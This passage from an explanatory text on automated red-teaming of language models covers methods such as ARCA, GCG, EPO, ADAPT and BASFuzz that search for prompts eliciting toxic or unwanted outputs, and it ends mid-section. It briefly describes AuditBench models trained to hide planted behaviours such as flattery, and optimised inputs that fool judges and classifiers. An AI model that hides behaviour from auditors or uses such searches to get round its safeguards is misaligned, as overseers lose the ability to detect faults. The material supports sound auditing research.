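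Word changes can also be easy to spot. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) had 378 people assess texts from nine word-changing methods, and the participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of models that link text to images, still changes characters rather than words because changing words makes it hard to preserve meaning.

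In LLM applications, tokens are often whole words, so replacing one can change a request's meaning or make it nonsensical. HotFlip kept the original label as the correct answer, so its changes had to preserve the meaning. A judge that reads the altered request can allow for a change in meaning. If a search turns "Italian" into "Chinese", the judge can check whether the assistant recommends a Chinese restaurant. The altered request still has to make sense, and HotFlip's estimate doesn't ensure this.

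## Auditing a language model as an optimisation problem: ARCA

HotFlip looks for inputs that make a classifier pick the wrong label from a short list. A language model writes text, so a bad output could be almost anything. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by searching over the prompt and the output together. They call the task auditing, and their algorithm is ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. They tested it on a 762-million-weight version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, both small models by today's standards.

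### The auditing objective

The tester first describes the behaviour as a function φ(x, o), the auditing objective, which scores a prompt x together with an output o. The search then has to

maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o,

where f(x) is the text the model writes after x if it picks the most probable token at every step. Without the constraint the problem would be trivial, since anyone can write a French prompt and put an English sentence after it. The hard part is finding a pair that the model itself produces.

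For a harmless example, suppose the tester wants prompts that the model completes with the name of a particular US senator, o*. Then φ(x, o) is 1 if o = o* and 0 otherwise. To find French prompts that the model completes in English, the tester can use

φ(x, o) = Σ log p_French(xᵢ) + Σ log p_English(oᵢ),

where a language-identification program supplies the probability that each token, taken by itself, is French or English. In the notation for search-based testing, D is now a set of pairs, φ takes the place of F, and the oracle O reports a failure when f(x) = o and φ(x, o) is above a threshold.

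A developer who has written φ could skip the search and use φ as a filter that blocks bad outputs while the application runs. Jones and colleagues give several reasons to search beforehand. An auditor can ignore a false alarm from φ, but a filter would withhold a good reply from a user. If φ detects only some cases of a failure, a filter lets the others through, whereas an auditor who finds a few cases can repair the whole class. This last reason depends on repairs generalising, and the retraining experiments with HotFlip suggest that they often do so only partly.

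### A constraint without a gradient

Gradients don't help satisfy the constraint f(x) = o. A small change to the numbers that represent the prompt usually leaves the most probable next token the same, and occasionally switches it to another. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches, so it doesn't show which changes bring the model closer to writing o.

ARCA replaces the constraint with a term that changes gradually, the log-probability of the output given the prompt:

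maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x), where log p(o | x) = Σ log p(oᵢ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁).

The weight λ sets how much this term counts. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, the constraint holds. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token's probability must also be above 0.5, and no other token can be more probable at its position.

When an output's probability is below 0.5, the term can guide the search but can't establish whether the model will write that output. An output of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, has a probability of 0.064, but the model still writes it if each token is the most likely at its step. An output whose tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.99 and 0.99 has a probability of 0.44, but the model writes something else if a different first token has a probability of 0.5. ARCA therefore still checks whether f(x) = o after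 each change.

ARCA searches over both the prompt x and the output o, even though the prompt determines the output, because this lets it edit the output directly. In the language example, it can put an English word into o even if the model would not yet write that word after x, and then adjust the prompt until the model does. This matters most for rare behaviours, where nearly every prompt gets the same poor score and a search over prompts alone has no score differences to guide it.

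### One update

ARCA starts with random tokens and works through the positions in turn, first in the prompt and then in the output, changing one token while the others stay fixed. To find the best token for a position exactly, it would have to run the model once for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Instead, it does the following:

1. Estimate the objective for every token in the vocabulary.
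2. Compute the true objective for the 32 tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Keep the best of the 32, and stop if the model now produces o from x and φ is high enough.

The estimate builds on HotFlip's first-order estimate but changes it in two ways. One is to compute part of the objective exactly. A new token in the output affects how probable the later tokens are, and it also has a probability of its own, given the text before it. The gradient misses the token's own probability, because a token influences only the model's predictions for what follows. For the last token of the output, the gradient of log p(o | x) is simply zero. ARCA therefore splits the objective for a token v at output position i into

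- an exact part, λ log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x), and
- an estimated part, φ(x, o with v at position i) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v).

A model computes a probability for every possible next token in each forward pass, so one pass gives the exact part for the whole vocabulary.

In this invented example, the output is currently "in old town", ARCA is replacing "old", and λ is 1. The table leaves out anything that is the same for all three candidates, including how English they are.

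| Candidate | Exact part (the candidate after "in") | Estimated part ("town" after the candidate) | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| a | −1.7 | −2.6 | −4.3 | −3.9 |
| river | −8.0 | −1.5 | −9.5 | not computed |

The estimated part alone would rank "river" first, because "town" is likely to follow it, but the model would rarely write "river" after "in". Adding the exact part ranks "the" and "a" highest. If the shortlist held only two candidates, ARCA would compute the true totals for these two and choose "a".

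The other difference from HotFlip is where ARCA takes the gradient. HotFlip takes it at the current token, and a straight-line estimate gets worse the further a replacement is from that token. ARCA puts 32 random tokens in the position, takes the gradient at each, and averages the results. Let g be the estimated part, and let e(v) be the embedding of token v, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The straight line at a random token u gives

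g(v) ≈ g(u) + (e(v) − e(u)) · ∇g(u) = e(v) · ∇g(u) + constant.

The constant does not depend on v, so ARCA can rank the whole vocabulary by taking the dot product of each embedding with the average gradient. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the vocabulary. Changing a prompt token works the same way, but without the exact part, because the objective does not include the prompt's own probability.

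If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each update takes about as much compute as 130 forward passes, instead of the 50,257 needed to try every token. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible pairs of an eight-token prompt and a three-token output. ARCA runs for at most 50 rounds and computes the true objective for at most 17,600 of these pairs.

### How well the search worked

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with two earlier methods. AutoPrompt also uses a gradient to shortlist tokens, but it takes only one gradient, at the current token, and computes no part of its estimate exactly. GBDA adjusts the probabilities of the tokens at each position instead of swapping the tokens themselves.

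In the main test, each method was given a fixed output and had to find a prompt of two to eight tokens that the model would complete with that output. The outputs were short comments from news sites that at least half of raters had called toxic. A prompt could not share tokens with its output, so a method could not succeed by merely getting the model to repeat the prompt.

On the 592 three-token outputs, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these outputs may be impossible to get from any prompt, so the researchers also calculated a normalised success rate, which counts only the outputs that at least one run of any method produced. On GPT-2, averaged over prompt lengths, this rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. Because the output was fixed, the exact part of the estimate made no difference in this test, and ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt came from averaging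 the gradients.

The comparison between methods is fair because all three share the same denominator. But 58% is too high an estimate of how often an auditor would succeed, because the normalised rate also excludes any output that some prompt would produce but no method found. Successful ARCA searches for three-token outputs took an average of only 11.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

The lead was smaller when the outputs were the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. The researchers ran this test once with any prompt allowed and once with lowercase prompts only. They added the lowercase restriction because many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalised words. GBDA never got above 5%.

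| Model | Prompts allowed | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

Some of the prompts revealed factual errors. GPT-2 completed a mention of an Oklahoma senator with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas. Other completions were out of date, such as one that named Rick Scott as governor of Florida, an office he left in January 2019. These completions are weak evidence of a fault in the model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its training data could hardly have included later changes of office. The search also started from a target name and tried thousands of prompts to produce it, and completing a prompt of two or three words is not really the same as answering a question wrongly.

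ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt was clearest when the output was not fixed. In searches for French or German prompts that GPT-2 completes in English, ARCA sometimes succeeded and AutoPrompt never did. AutoPrompt also never found innocuous prompts with toxic completions, while ARCA found them more reliably than it found the French and German prompts. Jones and colleagues credit the exact part of ARCA's estimate, which helps only when the output can change. This is plausible, but ARCA also averaged gradients in these tests, which may explain some of its advantage.

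### The fooled toxicity classifier

Jones and colleagues found that the score from a neural toxicity classifier, a model trained to estimate how offensive a text is, did not work as the objective for the toxicity search. The search returned pairs that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. They report this in one sentence and do not say how often it happened. It is unsurprising because the classifier makes errors, and a search for extreme scores will find the texts on which it is most wrong. HotFlip deliberately searches for inputs that cause such errors.

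They replaced it with a simpler objective, which ran a toxicity classifier on each token separately and added up the logarithms of the results, as in the formula for French and English. A search can't exploit the way this objective handles combinations of words, because it ignores them. A pair counted as a success if every token in the prompt had a toxicity probability below 1% and at least one token in the output had a probability above 50%. The drawback is that a prompt made of individually harmless words passes as innocuous even if it is offensive as a phrase.

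The language searches suggest that scoring tokens separately does not solve the problem either. Many of the supposedly French prompts contain words such as "chef", "tenant", "latitude" and "conduit", which are spelled the same in English. The supposedly German ones often contain "albeit", which is not a German word, and "tore", which is a word in both languages. GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, so its English continuations of these prompts are not very surprising. The search met the objective as written, but a tester would have learned little from it about whether the model answers French speakers in English.

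### Unnatural prompts and larger models

Left to itself, ARCA often returns gibberish. To get more readable prompts, Jones and colleagues added a fluency term to the objective, the average log-probability that the model gives each prompt token after the ones before it:

1/(m − 1) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to m.

They tried several weights for this term and fixed the opening words of some prompts by hand. The results were more natural, but even the language prompts they chose to feature were sometimes ungrammatical or missing spaces. For a developer, an odd prompt is more useful as a clue to an underlying weakness than as a sign of what users will run into. The developer then needs to check for that weakness with ordinary requests.

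Better models gave more natural prompts even without the fluency term. The researchers used GPT-3, a larger model, to measure the prompts' log-perplexity (the average negative log-probability of a token). Prompts found on GPT-J scored between 0.6 and 5 points lower than those found on GPT-2. With natural logarithms, a one-point drop makes the average token about 2.7 times as probable.

ARCA needs white-box access, so the researchers also tested whether prompts found on an open model work on a closed one. They gave GPT-3 a random sample of 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 write two-token toxic comments. GPT-3 wrote the identical comment for 4% of the prompts and began with the same token for 50%. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21% to be toxic. Some of the weaknesses therefore seem to carry over. However, they did not measure how often GPT-3 writes something toxic after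 similar prompts chosen without a search, so it is hard to tell how much of the 21% is due to ARCA.

### What a failed search means

Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model does not have a particular failure as an unsolved problem. Their results show that a failed search does not prove the failure is absent. AutoPrompt found no examples of GPT-2 switching from French to English, so an auditor who used only that method might have concluded that it never does, but ARCA found many examples in the same model.

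When ARCA fails to find an input, one may well still exist. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods for recovering the exact input behind a known output. The inputs were random sequences of one to ten tokens, and the model was small, with 33 million weights. Given the model's scores for every possible next token, ARCA recovered 10.1% of the inputs, while a new method called SODA recovered 79.5% with similar computing time. Given only 25 tokens of output text, ARCA recovered 1.6% and SODA 3.6%. This task is harder than ARCA's original one, in which any prompt that produces the output will do.

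Skapars and colleagues call a failed search "ambiguous" because there may be no such input, the input may be longer or shorter than the search assumed, or the search may have missed it. They can at least estimate how often the search misses an existing input from SODA's success rate. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations, so it misses about one in ten. That figure applies to random inputs, one small model and a search with full access to the model's scores.

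Other researchers estimate how often a behaviour occurs instead of asking whether any input triggers it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes a small model produce a particular token, even when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling. In their tests, searching for triggering inputs worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values. But in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest outputs, input searches often find no triggering input and wrongly estimate the chance as zero. Their own method avoids many of these false zeros by searching over the model's internal values instead of its tokens, but it can also be inaccurate if those values do not follow the distribution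 it assumes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), which has the same first author as ARCA, forecasts unwanted behaviour from a test in which it may never have occurred. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to the highest one expected among far more queries. Its forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so it can't use the candidates from a guided search.

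### From tokens to investigators

Newer auditing work has largely moved from swapping tokens to having a language model write the prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to read a target output and write a prompt that leads another model to produce it. Jacob Steinhardt co-authored both this paper and the ARCA paper. ARCA has to start a new search for every output, while the investigator model does most of its searching once, during training. Its prompts are mostly readable because it is a language model.

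The first investigator soon found the shortcut of asking the target model to repeat the desired text. ARCA's rule against shared tokens had blocked such prompts. Li and colleagues instead trained further investigators, penalising prompts that earlier ones would have written. These investigators found other approaches, such as opening with a table of relevant facts.

The investigator can also search for prompts that produce a reply that fits a description rather than an exact text, with a second model as judge. In one test, the goal was to make a model with 8 billion weights support common misconceptions, and the judge counted a success for 85% of the misconceptions within 25 attempts each. One listed success began with a question about how matadors provoke bulls. The model replied that both the movement and the colour of the cape are meant to make the bull charge, which counted as support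 for the myth that red makes bulls angry. The researchers also report that some prompts exploited errors in their judges, as Jones and colleagues had found with the toxicity classifier.

The behaviour that such a search targets can still be too rare for the investigator to learn from. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the research organisation Transluce, describes a remedy called the propensity bound. It is a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, calculated using a second model, and it gives the investigator a smoother signal than success or failure. ARCA's log-probability term serves a similar purpose for a fixed output.

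Auditors now also have models with known faults to practise on. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, in each of 56 models and trained them not to admit to it. An investigator model then questioned each one and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internal numbers did less well than that tool. None of the tools searched token by token as ARCA does, so the results do not show how ARCA would compare.

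Planted faults need to be checked before they are used to test an audit method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each of 13 AuditBench models to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven models passed. An audit of one of the other six may find nothing because the fault is too weak to show up reliably, rather than because the audit method is poor.

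## How far the gradient can be trusted: ADAPT

HotFlip and ARCA both use a gradient to guess which changes to a text are worth trying. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured how good these guesses are and built a search method that relies on them less. They searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The goal is harmless, and the search needs no judge because a program can read the feature's activation directly from the model.

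At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which researchers believe encodes far more concepts than it has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that converts this list, h, into a much longer list, z, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = f(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here f sets low values to zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b so that ĥ is close to h even though only a few entries of z are active at a time. Each entry of z is an internal feature, which is distinct from features of a request such as its tone or cuisine. In Gemma 2 2B, one internal feature is active in passages about magnets, and another on words such as "bit" and "little".

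Researchers usually learn what a feature responds to by running the model over a large collection of text and reading the passages that activate the feature most. This is efficient for thousands of features at once but takes a lot of computation for one, and it can find only passages that are in the collection. Cardoso and colleagues instead search for a prompt of about ten tokens that maximizes the feature's activation at the last token.

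### Greedy coordinate gradient

Their starting point was greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to test models' refusal training, but it works with any objective that has a gradient. In the feature tests, it repeats five steps 50 times:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, and use HotFlip's first-order estimate to predict the effect of every possible swap.
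2. For each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make 32 candidates by putting randomly drawn shortlisted tokens into randomly chosen positions, one swap per candidate.
4. Run the model on all 32 to get their true activations.
5. Keep the best one.

Suppose the target is the magnet feature and the prompt contains the phrase "a small wooden box". These invented figures show what might happen when GCG tries to replace "wooden":

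| Replacement | Estimated gain in activation | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| steel | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| magnetic | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| plastic | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| compass | 0.9 | 2.5 |

A search that used only the estimate would choose "steel". GCG would choose "magnetic" if the random draw included it, and otherwise might end up with "compass".

The draw often misses good swaps, because each step tests only 32 of the 5,120 on the shortlist (512 tokens at each of ten positions), or about 0.6%. Even so, most of the computation goes into testing. In each step, the gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and the exact scores take 32.

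### How good the guesses are

To test the accuracy of the gradient estimate, Cardoso and colleagues used saved GCG runs on 50 features. At the prompts along each run, they drew 64 new candidates from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and noted which ones raised the activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 places, whereas an accurate estimate would have put most of them near the top. The top places still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they included a few unusually good candidates.

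The gradient was still useful for choosing the 1,024. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and when the researchers drew tokens at random from all of it, improvements were more common towards the top of the ranking. The gradient therefore seems to identify fairly well which small part of the vocabulary to search, but it ranks the tokens within that part poorly.

The researchers also drew 64 candidates, without using the gradient, from the tokens to which the model assigned high probability at each position. The gradient ranked many of the improvements among these near the top, but it ranked a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, at the very bottom. A search that draws only from the gradient's shortlist would miss this second cluster.

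In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find prompts that lead a model to write the same continuations as an ordinary sentence does. They then removed one token at a time to see which mattered most. In models without chat training, the most influential token was more often a punctuation mark than any other part of speech. These prompts came from GCG, so it can evidently find some useful punctuation.

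An earlier measurement, from text retrieval, is more favourable to the gradient. In text retrieval, a model turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their true ranking. The gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. A random ranking would put it in the top ten 0.03% of the time with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size in one of their examples.

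The gradient estimate is far better than chance, but a search that always took the estimate's first choice would miss the best swap 91% of the time. Scoring the top ten exactly would reduce that to 42%. This is why GCG uses so much of its computation for exact scoring, and it fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a shortlist of 50 did much more damage than a shortlist of one.

The two measurements are compatible because Su and colleagues looked at where the single best swap ranks, while Cardoso and colleagues looked at where all the improvements rank. Cardoso and colleagues also found the largest gains near the top. Retrieval scores may also be easier to estimate, since some features respond to just one token, and Cardoso and colleagues compare finding that token to looking for a needle in a haystack.

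*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the errors to the distance between most of the vocabulary and the token where the search computes the gradient. The paper searches for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked to. Its search considered only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, estimated how uncertain each would make the model, and tested the eight with the highest estimates. Raising the limit generally reduced the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tested, and removing it reduced the number substantially.

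This supports their explanation but does not prove it. Earlier research found that glitch tokens tend to cluster, so staying near a known one could help even if the estimate were equally accurate everywhere. ARCA takes nearly the opposite approach to the same problem, averaging gradients from random tokens across the vocabulary.

### Local optima and starting points

Exact scoring stops GCG from treating a bad swap as a good one, but it doesn't help when every one-token swap makes the prompt worse. The prompt is then at a local optimum, even if a much better prompt exists. For example, a search that rewards natural text may be unable to get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", because both "Los York" and "New Angeles" are worse than the original. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes the same problem with words that consist of two tokens.

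Testing pairs of swaps would solve this, but there are too many of them. With ten positions and 512 shortlisted tokens for each, there are 45 pairs of positions and about 11.8 million double swaps.

Where a search gets stuck depends on where it starts. Thompson and colleagues ran a relative of GCG 60 times, from different random prompts, on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an older open model. The neuron responds strongly to phrases such as "for example". The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A tester who had done only the worst run would have underestimated the neuron's maximum activation by a factor of at least four.

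Cardoso and colleagues separated the effects of the starting prompt and of chance during the run. They ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, three times from one model-written prompt and three times from one prompt of random tokens. The model-written prompt led to a higher best activation in 62% of comparisons. But even runs from the same prompt typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text, because GCG draws its candidates at random.

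The 62% probably overstates the advantage of a model-written start. The researchers picked these two prompts because they did best and worst of six in the main benchmark, which included the same features. The test also can't show that model-written prompts are better in general, because it used only one prompt of each kind.

The effect was much larger when the starting text was already close to a solution. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used GCG to look for prompts that reproduce a model's responses to 100 ordinary instructions. They started some searches from arbitrary tokens and others from an instruction that GPT-4 had guessed from the responses. Starting from the guess gave the better result for 90% of the instructions. The guesses alone did only about as well as the searches from arbitrary tokens, so both the guess and the search contributed.

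The simplest precaution is to run many searches from different starting points. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), a study of prompts for classification tasks, notes that random search can beat more elaborate methods when local optima are densely packed, because it explores more regions.

### Fluency against activation: EPO

GCG's results are usually gibberish, mixing languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues designed evolutionary prompt optimisation, or EPO, to find more natural text. For a prompt t, it maximises

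f(t) − λH(t),

where f(t) is the activation and H(t) is the cross-entropy, which is ARCA's fluency term with the sign reversed, so lower values mean more fluent text. The weight λ determines how much activation the search will give up for fluency.

The best weight λ varies by feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt in the same way as GCG, then pools the copies and picks the best one for each λ. This produces a Pareto frontier, a range of compromises on which a prompt can gain activation only by losing fluency, or the reverse. With one prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

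One test looked for prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next word without containing "dog" themselves. EPO found a nearly grammatical line about animals that startle people, after which "dog" was about a fifth as likely as the model's first choice. Changing the line's last word from "a" to "your" made "dog" the first choice, 2.6 times as likely as the runner-up. The most effective prompt made "dog" about 100 times as likely as the runner-up, but its tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 18,840 equally likely ones. That figure was 91 for the line ending in "your" and is about 40 for ordinary snippets of the same length.

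Much of the search's power seems to come from strange text. Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the model's internal space and used a search method, EPO, to look for prompts that pushed the model furthest along each one. EPO beat the best of 100 million tokens of ordinary text when it could use any prompt, but did slightly worse than ordinary text when they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

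To escape local optima, EPO discards all but one of its prompts every 30 rounds and rebuilds the set from the survivor. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found in *ContextBench* that EPO still often gets stuck, so they tried changing several tokens at once. In one version, GPT-4o periodically suggests new prompts based on EPO's current ones. In another, the search keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and a second model fills in the rest. The improvement was modest: the first version beat plain EPO on 57% of features and the second on 60%.

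Low cross-entropy does not guarantee sensible text. Very low values often mean that the prompt repeats one word, so Graham and colleagues also set a minimum cross-entropy. In another test, EPO had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The rewritten sentence mentioned shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. Like the pairs that fooled ARCA's toxicity classifier, the rewrite met the objective without doing what the researchers wanted.

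### What ADAPT changes

ADAPT keeps GCG's swaps and exact scores but makes four changes.

The first is to choose its starting prompts by beam search. ADAPT begins with single tokens, extends them with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the most activating results. It also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt. If it could only add them at the end, each addition would move the point where the search measures the activation, so the search might keep repeating a word when the feature responds only to that word.

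After that, ADAPT switches at random between GCG's swaps and swaps based on the model's own predictions. The latter don't use the gradient, so they can find some of the useful punctuation that the gradient ranks last.

ADAPT also divides its prompts into three groups that start from separate beam searches. Each group has two guaranteed places, and the remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, up to a limit for each group. Otherwise, slight variations on one early success could take all the places.

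Finally, it adds a fluency penalty that grows during the run. At step t, the weight is

λₜ = λₘₐₓ / (1 + e^(−s(t − m))),

where m is the step at which the weight rises fastest and s sets how steep the rise is. The weight starts low, which leaves the search free to explore, and levels off near λₘₐₓ.

### The comparison

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, comparing it with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a gradient-free beam search that adds tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Each run took about 80 seconds on one GPU. The researchers divided the activation of each method's best prompt by the highest activation they had for the feature on ordinary text, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the feature more strongly than any known example. They also recorded where the prompt would rank among the top 15 examples.

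The table gives the share of features on which the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column:

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two tended to fail on different features. This is a good reason to combine gradient swaps with beam search, and ADAPT's average ratio matched or beat the others' in every layer. But the experiment compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed. It also covered only one small model and prompts of roughly ten tokens.

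EPO's poor result depends on the measure. The comparison counted only activation, while EPO also optimized for fluency. GCG was also scored on the best of six separate runs per feature, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations on one another. Graham and colleagues compared the two methods on 205 features and counted only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features, largely because most of GCG's text fell outside that range. The range is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 is equivalent to choosing among about 8,100 equally likely tokens at each step.

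Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty helps to reveal what a feature responds to. When they added a constant penalty to GCG, heavier weights led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the known examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Among GCG's prompts, those with higher activation tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645).

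These results do not test ADAPT's own penalty, which is weak early in the run. They also concern how well a prompt reveals a feature's pattern, not whether anyone would write that prompt.

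## Tree search: BASFuzz and stress tests of LLM planners

A tester with black-box access has no gradient, so the only way to learn what an edit does is to run the application on the edited text and score the response. A search can organise these trials as a tree. The original text is the root, and each edit is a branch to a new text, which can be edited further. The search uses the scores to choose which branches to extend.

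Suppose a search can replace the words "direct", "restaurant", "rated" and "minimum" in the request "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4". With ten substitutes for each word, the first level of the tree has 40 texts. The whole tree contains 11⁴ − 1 = 14,640 different altered texts, because each of the four words can stay as it is or take any of ten other forms. Testing them all at five seconds each would take about 20 hours. With 20 replaceable words, there would be almost 7 × 10²⁰ texts.

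The search can reach the same text by several paths, since the order in which it replaces "rated" and "minimum" doesn't matter. Storing every result therefore keeps it from evaluating the same text again. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) report that storing results made one method five times faster in *TextAttack*, a software library for searches of this kind.

### Greedy and beam search

Greedy search tests every text on the first level, keeps the one with the worst response, and repeats from there. Beam search, which HotFlip combined with gradients, keeps several texts at each level. A version of greedy search that takes less compute first ranks the words by how much masking each one changes the score. It then works down the ranking, trying substitutes for one word at a time.

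Changing every word in a 20-word text, with ten substitutes for each, takes 220 queries with the ranking method, 2,100 with plain greedy search and 7,800 with a beam of four. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for the ranking method and with the square of the length for the other two.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared such methods on two kinds of text classifier common at the time. The searches replaced words with near-synonyms until the classifier changed its label. The table gives the results for one classifier, BERT, on Yelp reviews, using one list of substitutes. Particle swarm optimisation, in the last row, repeatedly alters and mixes a population of 60 texts.

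| Search method | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Greedy, words ranked by masking | 33.2% | 187 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The best search method depended on the query budget. On both sets of reviews in the benchmark, the ranking methods did well with few queries, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them with a larger budget. On single sentences, the ranking often didn't help enough to justify the queries it uses, one per word before the search tries any substitutes.

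Widening the beam brought little benefit. On the Yelp reviews, the longest texts, doubling the width from four to eight raised the number of queries by 84% to 95%. The success rate rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points in five of the six settings and by 1.4 points in the sixth.

The permitted edits mattered far more than the search method. The same greedy search, run on the same reviews and classifier, succeeded 39.5% of the time with one list of substitutes and its constraints, 63.2% with another, and 93.2% with a third. Yoo and colleagues point out that researchers often introduce a new search method together with a new set of edits, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the improvement.

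### How BASFuzz chooses its edits

*BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to find failures in language models on ordinary tasks, mainly translation into English. In its opening example, a slight change to the wording of a German contract leads the model to translate permission to end the contract as an obligation to end it.

BASFuzz may edit both the text and the instruction that asks for a translation. It works as follows:

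1. Set aside common words such as "the" and "and". Mask each remaining word in turn, and rank the words by how much the translation deteriorates.
2. Take the next word in the ranking and look up its synonyms, near-synonyms, and broader and narrower terms in a multilingual dictionary database. Keep the ten that are closest in meaning according to a language model's embeddings.
3. Put each substitute into every text on the beam, and run the translation model on the results.
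4. Stop if a translation scores below the failure threshold. Otherwise choose texts for the next beam and return to the second step, until there are no words left.

The score is BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human reference translation, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

BLEU = BP × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4).

Pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the model's translation that also appear in the reference, and BP penalizes translations that are too short. The goal of the search is to lower BLEU, and the failure oracle reports a failure when BLEU falls below 0.2.

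This oracle can pass bad translations and fail good ones. Suppose the reference is "The tenant may terminate the contract under the following conditions", and the model writes "must" instead of "may". Nine of the ten words still match, as do seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and four of seven four-word sequences. BLEU is 0.71, so the translation passes even though it contains the kind of error in the contract example. "The renter can end the lease in these cases" is a reasonable translation, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so P₄ is zero. BLEU is then also zero, unless the software adjusts for missing matches.

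Another problem is that BASFuzz compares the translation of each edited text with the reference translation of the original. Xiao and colleagues give "car" as a possible replacement for "vehicle". A model that translates "car" correctly loses points because its output matches the reference less closely.

### Accepting a worse step

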